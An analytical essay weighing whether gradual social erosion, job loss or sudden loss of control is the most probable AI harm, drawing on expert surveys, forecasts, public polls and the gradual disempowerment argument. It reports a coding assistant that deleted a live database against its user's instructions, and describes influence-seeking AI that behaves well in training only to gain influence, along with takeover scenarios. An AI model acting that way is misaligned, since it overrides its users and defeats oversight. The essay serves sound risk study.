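# Which AI harm is most probable: gradual social erosion, job loss or sudden loss of control

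## The three harms and what "most probable" means

People who expect serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the form it will most likely take. Some expect a slow weakening of relationships, judgement and human influence over institutions, and others a large-scale loss of paid work. A third group worries most about a sudden event in which AI systems escape human control. For example, in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had left Google to speak openly about AI as a threat to human survival, told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who had warned about the ethical risks of AI. He did not consider hers "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the interview as an instance of a wider habit of treating social and existential risks as separate subjects.

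Gradual social erosion means slow damage from AI use to relationships, shared trust, independent judgement or people's influence over institutions. An example is a man who takes every quarrel and hard decision to a chatbot, and after a few years has fewer friends to ask and less practice at deciding alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, treat much of this as a loss of autonomy. They describe autonomous people as having values of their own and the freedom to act on them, both of which depend on being able to understand and plan. They cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies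 respond to AI risks, uses a broader category that also includes people who feel disempowered or can no longer shape a fulfilling life.

Labour displacement is the loss of paid work, through dismissals or missing hires, because AI does the tasks instead. It affects a translator whose agency stops sending her manuals, and a graduate when an employer who would have hired him never advertises the junior post, although he may never find out. Displacement is narrower than exposure, a common term in this literature. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could perform or complement some of the tasks in them. A worker in an exposed job may end up better paid if AI makes her more productive and demand for her output grows.

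Sudden loss of control is an event, lasting hours to months, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or reverse it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a coding assistant wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. People regained control easily, so the incident was only a small-scale version of the harm.

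Whether the database incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Stix and colleagues conclude that the incident fits. It does not fit the definition in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which required that people have no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition defines it slightly more widely, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A forecaster using the European definition should put the probability of loss of control at 100%, since it has already occurred. Another using the *International AI Safety Report* could give a very low figure, even if the two agree on every fact.

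### What people lose, and how fast they lose it

What people lose and how fast they lose it are separate questions, but the usual names for the three harms mix them. "Job loss" describes only the loss. "Gradual social erosion" and "sudden loss of control" also include a speed, which makes it easy to assume that relationships can only decay slowly and control can only vanish overnight. Job loss can happen quickly or slowly. A firm can close a department in a week, or it can reach the same headcount over fifteen years by not replacing people who retire.

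People can also lose control gradually. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their own control weakens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that the passive route could end in an existential catastrophe without any single leap in AI capability. The passive route counts here as gradual social erosion, because the definition of that harm includes influence over institutions. If a poll offered only "social harm" and "loss of control" as answers, people who share the paper's view would split between the two more or less at random.

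Slow causes can also have fast effects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and illustrates the gradual one with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. One large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and leading US stock indices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. The crash followed a shift to automated trading that had taken years. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions similarly weaken economies, institutions and trust until some trigger causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

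Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual harm include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise against it, and their reaction could reverse a slow decline or turn it into an abrupt conflict. This is a reason to doubt that gradual harm would follow a smooth downward line. It does not show that gradual harm is improbable, because Jedlička describes these mechanisms without estimating their strength.

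One harm can also lead to another. In Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, AI displaces human labour, and people can no longer afford basic needs and so lose their autonomy. Chin also gives political instability as a possible second-order effect of mass unemployment. Social harm could conceivably lead to loss of control too. Bengio and colleagues note that people who grow attached to AI systems may try to remove the restrictions on them for ethical reasons. A single chain of events could therefore count under all three headings, though none of these links comes with a probability.

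### What a probability claim has to specify

To be checkable, the claim that job loss is the most probable harm must specify an event, a severity threshold (how much damage counts as the harm having happened), a time period, and a comparison with a world without AI.

Thresholds in current use differ widely. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death is enough for a "serious incident" (European Commission, *Article 3*). California's Senate Bill 53 sets "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It also notes that an earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold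 at 800 million deaths and produced lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

Some thresholds are easier for one kind of harm to meet because of how they are defined. The Californian law requires the damage to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) helps to make weapons of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Ten million lost jobs or a generation of lonelier people would not qualify.

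*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from open sources, describes it as a matter of degree, whereas researchers once treated it as a line that a system either crosses or does not. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees. "Deviation" causes limited harm and people contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They put the border between the first two at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

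Existential catastrophe is at the top of the scale. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the simple definition of it as human extinction. Kasirzadeh's definition also includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. This wider definition affects any ranking of the harms, because social erosion or job loss could then reach the top of the scale without killing everyone.

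The period a forecast covers can change the probability as much as the threshold does. An event with a constant 1% chance each year has about a 5% chance of happening within five years and a 53% chance within 75. Slow harms don't happen on a particular date, so a forecaster has to choose a measurable line, such as a certain fall in employment, and ask whether the world will cross it within the period.

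The slow harms are the hardest to compare with a world without AI, because people would lose jobs and friends there too. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which existing vulnerabilities lead people to use AI more heavily, so a survey that finds heavy chatbot users to be lonelier may have found lonely people who turned to chatbots. Plentiful evidence of social harm can therefore still show little about how much of that harm AI caused. Loss of control would be easy to attribute, since an AI takeover can't happen without AI, but it has few precedents to learn from.

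Even a fully specified probability doesn't measure how much a harm matters. Kasirzadeh lists four meanings of "risk" in the literature: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences, or expected harm. In her example, a language model has a 1% chance of giving incorrect medical advice in a consultation and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Someone who calls job loss "the biggest risk" may mean either probability or expected harm, and the two can produce opposite rankings.

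### A ranking with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster assigns the following probabilities for the next ten years, counting only harm that would not have happened without AI. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. "Noticeable" means that official statistics or a public inquiry can detect the harm in at least one country. "Irreversible" means that society never recovers from a catastrophic outcome.

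| Harm | Any noticeable harm | Catastrophic outcome | Irreversible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual social erosion | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| Labour displacement | 80% | 10% | 1% |
| Sudden loss of control | 30% | 8% | 5% |

Social erosion is the most probable noticeable harm, labour displacement is the most probable catastrophe, and loss of control is the most probable irreversible outcome. A forecaster can hold all three views at once because each applies a different threshold of severity.

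The probabilities of the three noticeable harms add up to 205% because all three can happen in the same decade. Probabilities must sum to 100% only when exactly one of the outcomes can happen. The catastrophic column adds up to 23%, but that would be the chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two of the catastrophes could coincide. If they were independent, the chance would be about 21%, and if social and control catastrophes occurred only in worlds that also had a jobs catastrophe, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that they did not assess the joint probability of the outcomes in their own results, and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. A forecaster who wants shares that sum to 100% has to ask a different question, such as which harm will be the first to reach the catastrophic level, with "none" among the answers.

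The columns overlap, since every irreversible outcome is also catastrophic and noticeable, so using them directly to calculate expected harm would count the worst outcomes three times. Subtracting each column from the one before it gives separate bands. For labour displacement, 80% minus 10% leaves a 70% chance of harm that is noticeable but not catastrophic, and 10% minus 1% leaves a 9% chance of a catastrophe from which society recovers. Expected harm is the sum of each band's probability multiplied by a severity weight. With weights of 1, 10 and 20, the expected harm from labour displacement is 0.70 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.80.

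| Harm | Noticeable only | Catastrophic, reversible | Irreversible | Expected harm, weights 1, 10, 20 | Expected harm, weights 1, 100, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual social erosion | 90% | 4% | 1% | 1.50 | 105 |
| Labour displacement | 70% | 9% | 1% | 1.80 | 110 |
| Sudden loss of control | 22% | 3% | 5% | 1.52 | 503 |

Labour displacement ranks first under the mild weights and loss of control under the steep ones. If the lower two weights stay at 1 and 10, loss of control overtakes labour displacement when an irreversible outcome counts 27 times as much as a noticeable one. Under weights of 1, 3 and 10, social erosion ranks first, scoring 1.12 against 1.07 for labour displacement and 0.81 for loss of control. Data on jobs or chatbots cannot settle these weights, because they are judgements about how much worse it is to lose the future than to live through a very bad decade.

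Steep weights also make the ranking depend heavily on the probability of an irreversible outcome that has never happened. The 5% chance of that outcome contributes 500 of the 503 points for loss of control. If the forecaster lowers it to 1% and keeps her other estimates for the three thresholds, the total drops to about 107 and labour displacement ranks first again.

Two people can accept every number in these tables and still name different harms as "most probable." Even if they name the same one, they may disagree about nearly everything else. Anyone who names a single harm has to say how severe it must be to count and by when. If the claim is meant to guide spending or effort, they also have to state their severity weights.

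## How 272 experts rated the harms, and how forecasters and the public differ

The invented forecaster rated three harms on one scale. Few real surveys do this, because most ask about the danger from AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 separate risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

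Experts gave probabilities only for risks in fields they said they knew. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific protections, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which both make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The researchers deliberately described the mitigations briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

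The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. A loss of more than $100 billion therefore counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

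MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* ranks the risks by "expected severity", an average between 1 and 5 calculated from each expert's points. In its example, a risk with 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic scores 2.55. The average treats the five levels as equally far apart, although "substantial" means up to 99 deaths and "catastrophic" more than a million. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, the same as a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe, though most people would not call the two equally bad. The probabilities of a catastrophic outcome are therefore a better guide here than the severity ranking.

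### Matching the categories to the three harms

The table lists the categories closest to gradual social erosion, job loss and sudden loss of control, with the number of experts who claimed expertise in each. None of the 24 categories exactly matches any of these three harms.

| Harm | Closest category in the study | Experts | Catastrophic outcome by 2030, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual social erosion | Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 5–10% |
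| Gradual social erosion | Loss of human agency | 127 | 5–10% |
| Gradual social erosion | Loss of consensus reality | 112 | 5–10% |
| Labour displacement | Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 11% |
| Sudden loss of control | Misalignment | 125 | 9% |
| Sudden loss of control | Dangerous capabilities (in part) | 120 | 12% |

The ranges for social erosion follow from two of the study's results. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five others stayed above 10%.

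Overreliance partly fits gradual social erosion, since it includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties. But it also includes a patient who follows bad AI advice in a medical emergency and, in one expert's example, lawyers who took AI-invented material to court. Loss of human agency fits better because it describes people who hand key decisions to AI and can no longer shape their own lives. In loss of consensus reality, personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts.

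Power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power and resources in the hands of whoever owns or has access to the most capable systems, is harder to classify. There is a good argument for counting it as gradual social erosion, which includes people's loss of influence over institutions. The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual and 11% with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues also cite the gradual disempowerment argument when discussing why such risks persist. Social erosion looks considerably less dangerous if power centralisation is left out.

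"Inequality and unemployment" is also a loose match for labour displacement. It covers worse working conditions and a wider gap between rich and poor, both of which can occur without anyone losing a job. Some displacement falls under "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" instead, where one expert wrote about unemployed software-engineering graduates.

Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers, its users or people in general, can occur without any loss of control. One expert gave the example of a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database. Another expected many narrow systems to each do limited economic damage while optimising something like profit or user engagement. Enough such systems could together cause $100 billion in damage without any of them escaping human control.

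Dangerous capabilities are skills such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation (an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself). The category includes harm from people who misuse these skills as well as harm from misaligned AI or accidents. One expert counted casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where soldiers on both sides are using the technology as they intend. The study has no figure specifically for sudden loss of control. Adding the figures for misalignment and dangerous capabilities would not produce one because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan (2026) notes in announcing the results.

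### What the probabilities mean

Under business as usual, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). They gave misalignment about a 17% chance, falling by 8 percentage points to 9% with mitigations, one of the largest drops in the study. They gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance with mitigations. This estimate fell by less than misalignment's, so it must have been between 11% and about 19% under business as usual, which could be above or below misalignment's. The two-point gap with mitigations is weak evidence that inequality and unemployment are more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe, because different panels rated the two risks and only 66 people claimed expertise in inequality and unemployment.

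The larger drop for misalignment may not mean that it is easier to fix than unemployment, because, as Saeri and colleagues caution, a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall. Comparing proportional drops helps a little. Mitigations cut the probability of misalignment by nearly half and that of power centralisation by about 40%, a small difference. The drop for misalignment also depends on what each expert thought "pragmatic" meant. One expert expected much of the drop to come from slower AI progress and from rules forcing AI companies to adopt basic internal security. A reader who doubts that governments will do either has reason to stay closer to 17%.

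All of these figures are means, which a minority with very high estimates can pull upwards. If nine experts say 5% and one says 80%, the mean is 12.5%, more than twice what nine of the ten said. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were among the risks on which they were furthest apart.

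In their written comments, the experts disagreed sharply about misalignment. One expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned system to run a sustained cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Others held that AI has no goals of its own, and that any harm comes from values people have built into it. The 17% figure is an average across both groups, and few experts may hold a view close to it.

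The financial threshold is a bigger problem for labour displacement than for any other harm on the list. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who had earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as "catastrophic" even if society as a whole were flourishing. That loss is $100 billion, less than a thousandth of annual world output, which exceeds $100 trillion. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins. If 300,000 of those engineers lost a year's pay, the $30 billion loss would fall in that gap. The 11% is best read as the chance of an expensive shock to the labour market or a comparable rise in inequality, and we can infer little from it about mass unemployment.

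Some experts thought that other risks had already crossed the financial threshold for a catastrophe. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, and one expert wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already cost more than that. On this view, a catastrophe will occur by 2030 if current losses simply continue. Because "catastrophe" also covers a pandemic started by a rogue AI system, a figure like 21.5% may sound more alarming than it is.

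The experts also lacked a common baseline. One asked whether "harm" meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI, and gave the example of a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula overestimates some patients' kidney function, so fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover, the formula may not be what harms them. The right baseline is also unclear for job losses.

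### Why overreliance came 8th in one ranking and 20th in another

At the end of the survey, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them as causes of harm over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. Overreliance ranked 8th, although it ranked only 20th in expected severity.

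Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts may find risks outside their own field more vivid than specialists do, or they may care about things that the severity scale leaves out. The wording of the two questions suggests a third. The question about concern covered harm of any size, so a harm that is almost certain but only moderately bad can score high, while the severity score gives heavy weight to a chance of disaster. An expert could consistently believe that overreliance will hurt a great many people by 2030 but very probably won't kill a million.

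The scale is also badly suited to this harm. Its ten kinds of harm don't include loneliness, lost skill or weakened judgement, so experts have to convert these into deaths, money or rights. One expert gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of severe harm because some suicides had already been linked to people's daily use of chatbots as companions or therapists. A generation with fewer friends and less practice at making decisions would hardly register on the scale unless this also led to deaths, financial losses or damage to political institutions.

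The researchers caution that people may find it easier to picture the thresholds for a security disaster than for a gradual social or economic change. Their results support this only in part. Power centralisation is gradual, and it came 4th in expected severity. Inequality and unemployment and environmental harm are also mostly gradual, and both stayed above 10% with mitigations, while misalignment dropped to 9%. If being gradual were enough to lower a risk's ranking, these risks would have ranked lower too. Unlike overreliance, they have a natural unit on the scale, such as dollars, collapsed ecosystems or collapsed democracies. Saeri and colleagues may therefore have underestimated slow harms that people suffer in private, but not slow harms in general.

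The five-year period also matters. One expert who chose overreliance as a top concern described an erosion of judgement that "evolves silently" and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. That could be right even if the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 is low. Another expert, worried about loss of human agency, suspected that the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might all fall within the next five years, whenever those outcomes occur. A third put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10%, or 5% with mitigations, and gave gradual disempowerment as a reason.

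The researchers have published their data, so someone could test these explanations against each other. If the 111 people with expertise in overreliance named it as a top concern about as often as everyone else did, its vividness to outsiders could not explain the gap, which would then have to come from the scale or from the difference between the two questions.

### Why forecasters give lower numbers

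*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the 2022 tournament that set its threshold at 800 million deaths. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups gave far lower probabilities than the experts in the Delphi study.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
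| AI risk experts, 2025 (mean) | Misalignment causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | To 2030 | about 17%, or 9% with mitigations |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI kills more than 800 million people | To 2030 | 0.01% |
| Subject experts, 2022 (median) | AI kills more than 800 million people | To 2030 | 0.35% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | 0.38% |
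| Subject experts, 2022 (median) | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | 3% |

Much of the gap between 17% and 0.35% must come from the tournament's stricter threshold, which no financial loss, however large, could have met. The tournament's figures are also lower because they are medians, which a few very high estimates hardly move.

Estimates also depend on who gives them. The subject experts in the tournament gave a probability 35 times that of the superforecasters for the same event in the same period. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their own participants are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues add that their results are within an order of magnitude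 of those from forecasting platforms, but this is a loose standard that estimates of 2% and 20% would also meet.

Expectations of slow AI progress could explain some of the low figures. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, polled experts and superforecasters again in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Someone who believes those dates has good reason to think an AI takeover is unlikely before 2030, and will also expect humans to keep a lot of office work until then. The dates matter much less for social erosion, because people can already become dependent on current chatbots.

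Forecasters' recent record on AI progress is poor. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress himself. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but it reached 94% by September.

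This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters' low figures, at least where they depend on slow progress. It doesn't show that the true figure is near 17%, because revenue and mathematics scores are not harms, and a person can underestimate how fast AI improves while correctly judging how well people will contain it. Todd's result also does little to settle the ranking, since faster progress makes both job losses and loss of control more likely. The experts in the Delphi study answered in autumn 2025, before the progress of 2026, and might well give higher numbers today.

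Some people who work on the most capable systems are much more pessimistic than any tournament forecast. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 5% in the first five, but his view of current models implies that most of the risk comes later. Even a 1% risk by 2030 would be 100 times the superforecasters' figure for a less severe event.

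Hubinger knows the systems far better than most forecasters do. But people who think the danger is slight seldom make a career of preventing it, so the views of those who do are not a fair sample. Hubinger's estimate shows that a well-informed insider can take extinction seriously, and it should make forecasters who had dismissed the possibility reconsider, but one person's estimate is not enough to rank the three harms.

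### What the public fears

In an Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans, more people were concerned about job loss (64%) and losing the ability to think independently (56%) than about rogue AI (27%). With so many respondents, random sampling error is under half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the order, but the wording of the questions or the way Anthropic found its respondents could.

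The public's 27% for rogue AI isn't comparable to the 26.8% of experts who named weapons and cyberattacks. Each expert could choose at most three of 24 risks, so the average share could be no more than 12.5%, and 26.8% was the highest of all. In the public survey, the percentages for just three worries add up to 147%, so many people must have named more than one, and 27% is a low share.

The public's lower expectations of AI may be part of the reason. *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, compared the company's staff with US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the adults. People who don't expect AI to become that capable have less reason to worry about losing control of it. Todd found that the public underestimated recent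 progress, which suggests that some of these people will be surprised by how capable AI becomes.

A worry is also different from a prediction. How much people worry about something depends on how bad it would be and whether it would happen to them, as well as how likely they think it is. Someone with a large mortgage may lose sleep over a 10% chance of redundancy, while a neighbour who thinks a rogue AI system would be the worst event in history may never worry about it because he considers it so unlikely. Pollsters can ask people directly what they expect. In a Pew Research Center study published in April 2025, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the AI experts polled. Even these answers are imprecise, because "fewer jobs" could mean a few thousand fewer or fifty million fewer.

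Public worry is better evidence about harms that people can observe in their own lives. A translator whose agency has stopped sending her manuals to translate knows about lost work that may not appear in official statistics for a year, although she could be blaming AI for an ordinary slump in trade. People can also notice that they no longer write difficult letters without help. Almost nobody has comparable experience of losing control of a powerful AI system, so the 27% mostly reflects what people have read, heard and imagined, and is weak evidence either way about how likely that is to happen.

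People's beliefs about AI can themselves reduce shared trust. If people stop believing genuine photographs because they assume AI made them, trust has declined even if there are few fakes. Fear of a harm can also change whether it happens. Voters who are afraid of losing their jobs may press for laws that slow dismissals, which would make their fear look exaggerated afterwards. Fewer people worry about rogue AI, so politicians have less to gain by acting against it, however probable it is.

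## The argument that humans lose influence gradually

Politicians listen to worried voters partly because governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff ministries and serve in the army. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this dependence, and that people would then gradually lose much of their influence over the economy, culture and the state. In their account, this can happen without any AI system seizing power.

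The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments broadly give people what they want. These institutions also wage wars and cause pollution, but 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, points out in its profile of the problem that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them.

People influence these systems on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. A mine owner who cares nothing for his miners still needs enough of them alive and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this built-in influence is hard to recognise because every society has had it.

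If AI does the same work more cheaply, people lose influence as both workers and customers. Workers who have been replaced cannot strike, and without wages they have little spending to withhold in a boycott. AI may also pursue an institution's goals more single-mindedly than its staff did. A loan officer on commission may still turn away a customer whom the loan would ruin, while an AI system told to maximise lending revenue may approve it. Kulveit and colleagues expect damage in one system to spread to the others, until people can no longer control resources or affect what happens, and perhaps cannot even feed themselves. They count this as an existential catastrophe.

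Humans could lose influence gradually without anyone wanting it to happen. In a scenario sketched by 80,000 Hours, a financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. Both become more powerful, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but the company would lose too much money if they did.

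### Economy, culture and the state

Earlier machines mostly moved people from one kind of work to another, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI could shrink the role of human labour in the economy as a whole. Dockworkers, for example, can win better pay by striking, because ships cannot unload without them. If automated cranes and AI dispatchers run the port, the dockworkers lose both their wages and this bargaining power. Firms also make what paying customers want, so if AI-run companies do more of the buying, land and electricity may go to data centres before housing and farms.

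In culture, AI competes with people as authors, entertainers and friends. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make ever more addictive content. The audience's tastes change to suit that content, and a company that can change what people enjoy may also be able to change how they vote. Friends also keep a check on one another, and a woman who confides only in an AI companion has fewer people to tell her she is wrong or to go with her to a protest. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, but he acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence yet that such bonds replace human ones in the long term.

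These cultural changes could begin while people are still nominally doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect their users' judgement, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants distort their users' values and the teams still win because they are more efficient, important work could gradually reflect less of what people care about.

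States depend on their citizens partly for money. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a real say. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so important. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop working. A president who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse, but would not have that worry with autonomous drones.

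A government could try to protect human jobs by law. But companies that profit from replacing people would have more and more money for lobbying, and voters would form their opinions from media written largely by AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore do not expect people to be able to defend one system, such as the economy, by relying on others, such as government.

### Earlier and related scenarios

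Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described the idea before it had its name, calling it a "whimper" as opposed to a "bang". The whimper comes from AI's skill at reaching goals that people can measure. Trial and error can show which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police forces that use AI to reduce reported crime might eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. People correct the measures for a while, but as the systems become more complex, people need AI for the corrections as well, and that AI also pursues a measurable goal.

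The bang comes from AI systems that seek influence. Such systems would do well in training, because being useful is a good way to gain influence, and they would keep behaving well as long as that served their goal. Meanwhile, humans would slowly lose competence, and society would come to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. This would make a sudden loss of control possible, because a war or a serious cyberattack could set off that failure and leave the influence-seeking systems with no reason to cooperate.

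Christiano described what happens if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system follows its operator's wishes, and much of the later dispute is about whether they are right. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that in the most likely risk scenarios, very few humans understand the most important domains. The talk was still about AI taking over, so it doesn't clearly show that he ranks gradual disempowerment first.

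In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up to a collapse. She contrasts this with a "decisive" hypothesis, in which one misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) gains access to computers, factories and power grids. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing stops it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another slide into war. The scenario is a thought experiment, and she does not estimate its probability. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed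 without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Tighter connections are a reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but they do not show that survivors could never rebuild.

Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may run better than ever but stop serving people. The same observation can therefore support one hypothesis and weaken the other. For example, a tax office that works flawlessly with no human staff makes society look less fragile, but it also means that the state depends on fewer of its citizens.

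*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a model closer to Kasirzadeh's, in which AI causes several harms that make one another much worse and together cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. They worsen one another mainly because some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Emergencies can use up officials' time and money, as COVID-19 did in Britain, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Rich people, who could do the most about these harms, may barely notice them because private hospitals and gated communities shield them.

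The crisis could end with a few people holding extreme power, or with AI systems making most of the important decisions. It could also make a deliberate AI takeover easier, because an AI system that already runs much of a weakened society needs less skill to seize the rest. So evidence for gradual harm can also make sudden loss of control more probable.

Bales says he is not describing the most probable future. He compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, which looks for plausible failures without showing that any will happen. He sets aside AI's benefits and mentions only in passing that harms can offset each other, for example when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. He also assumes that change stays slow enough for people to follow and that nobody builds an AI agent with unlimited ambitions. These assumptions exclude most sudden scenarios, so his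 model is not evidence that gradual ones are more likely.

### When job loss becomes loss of control

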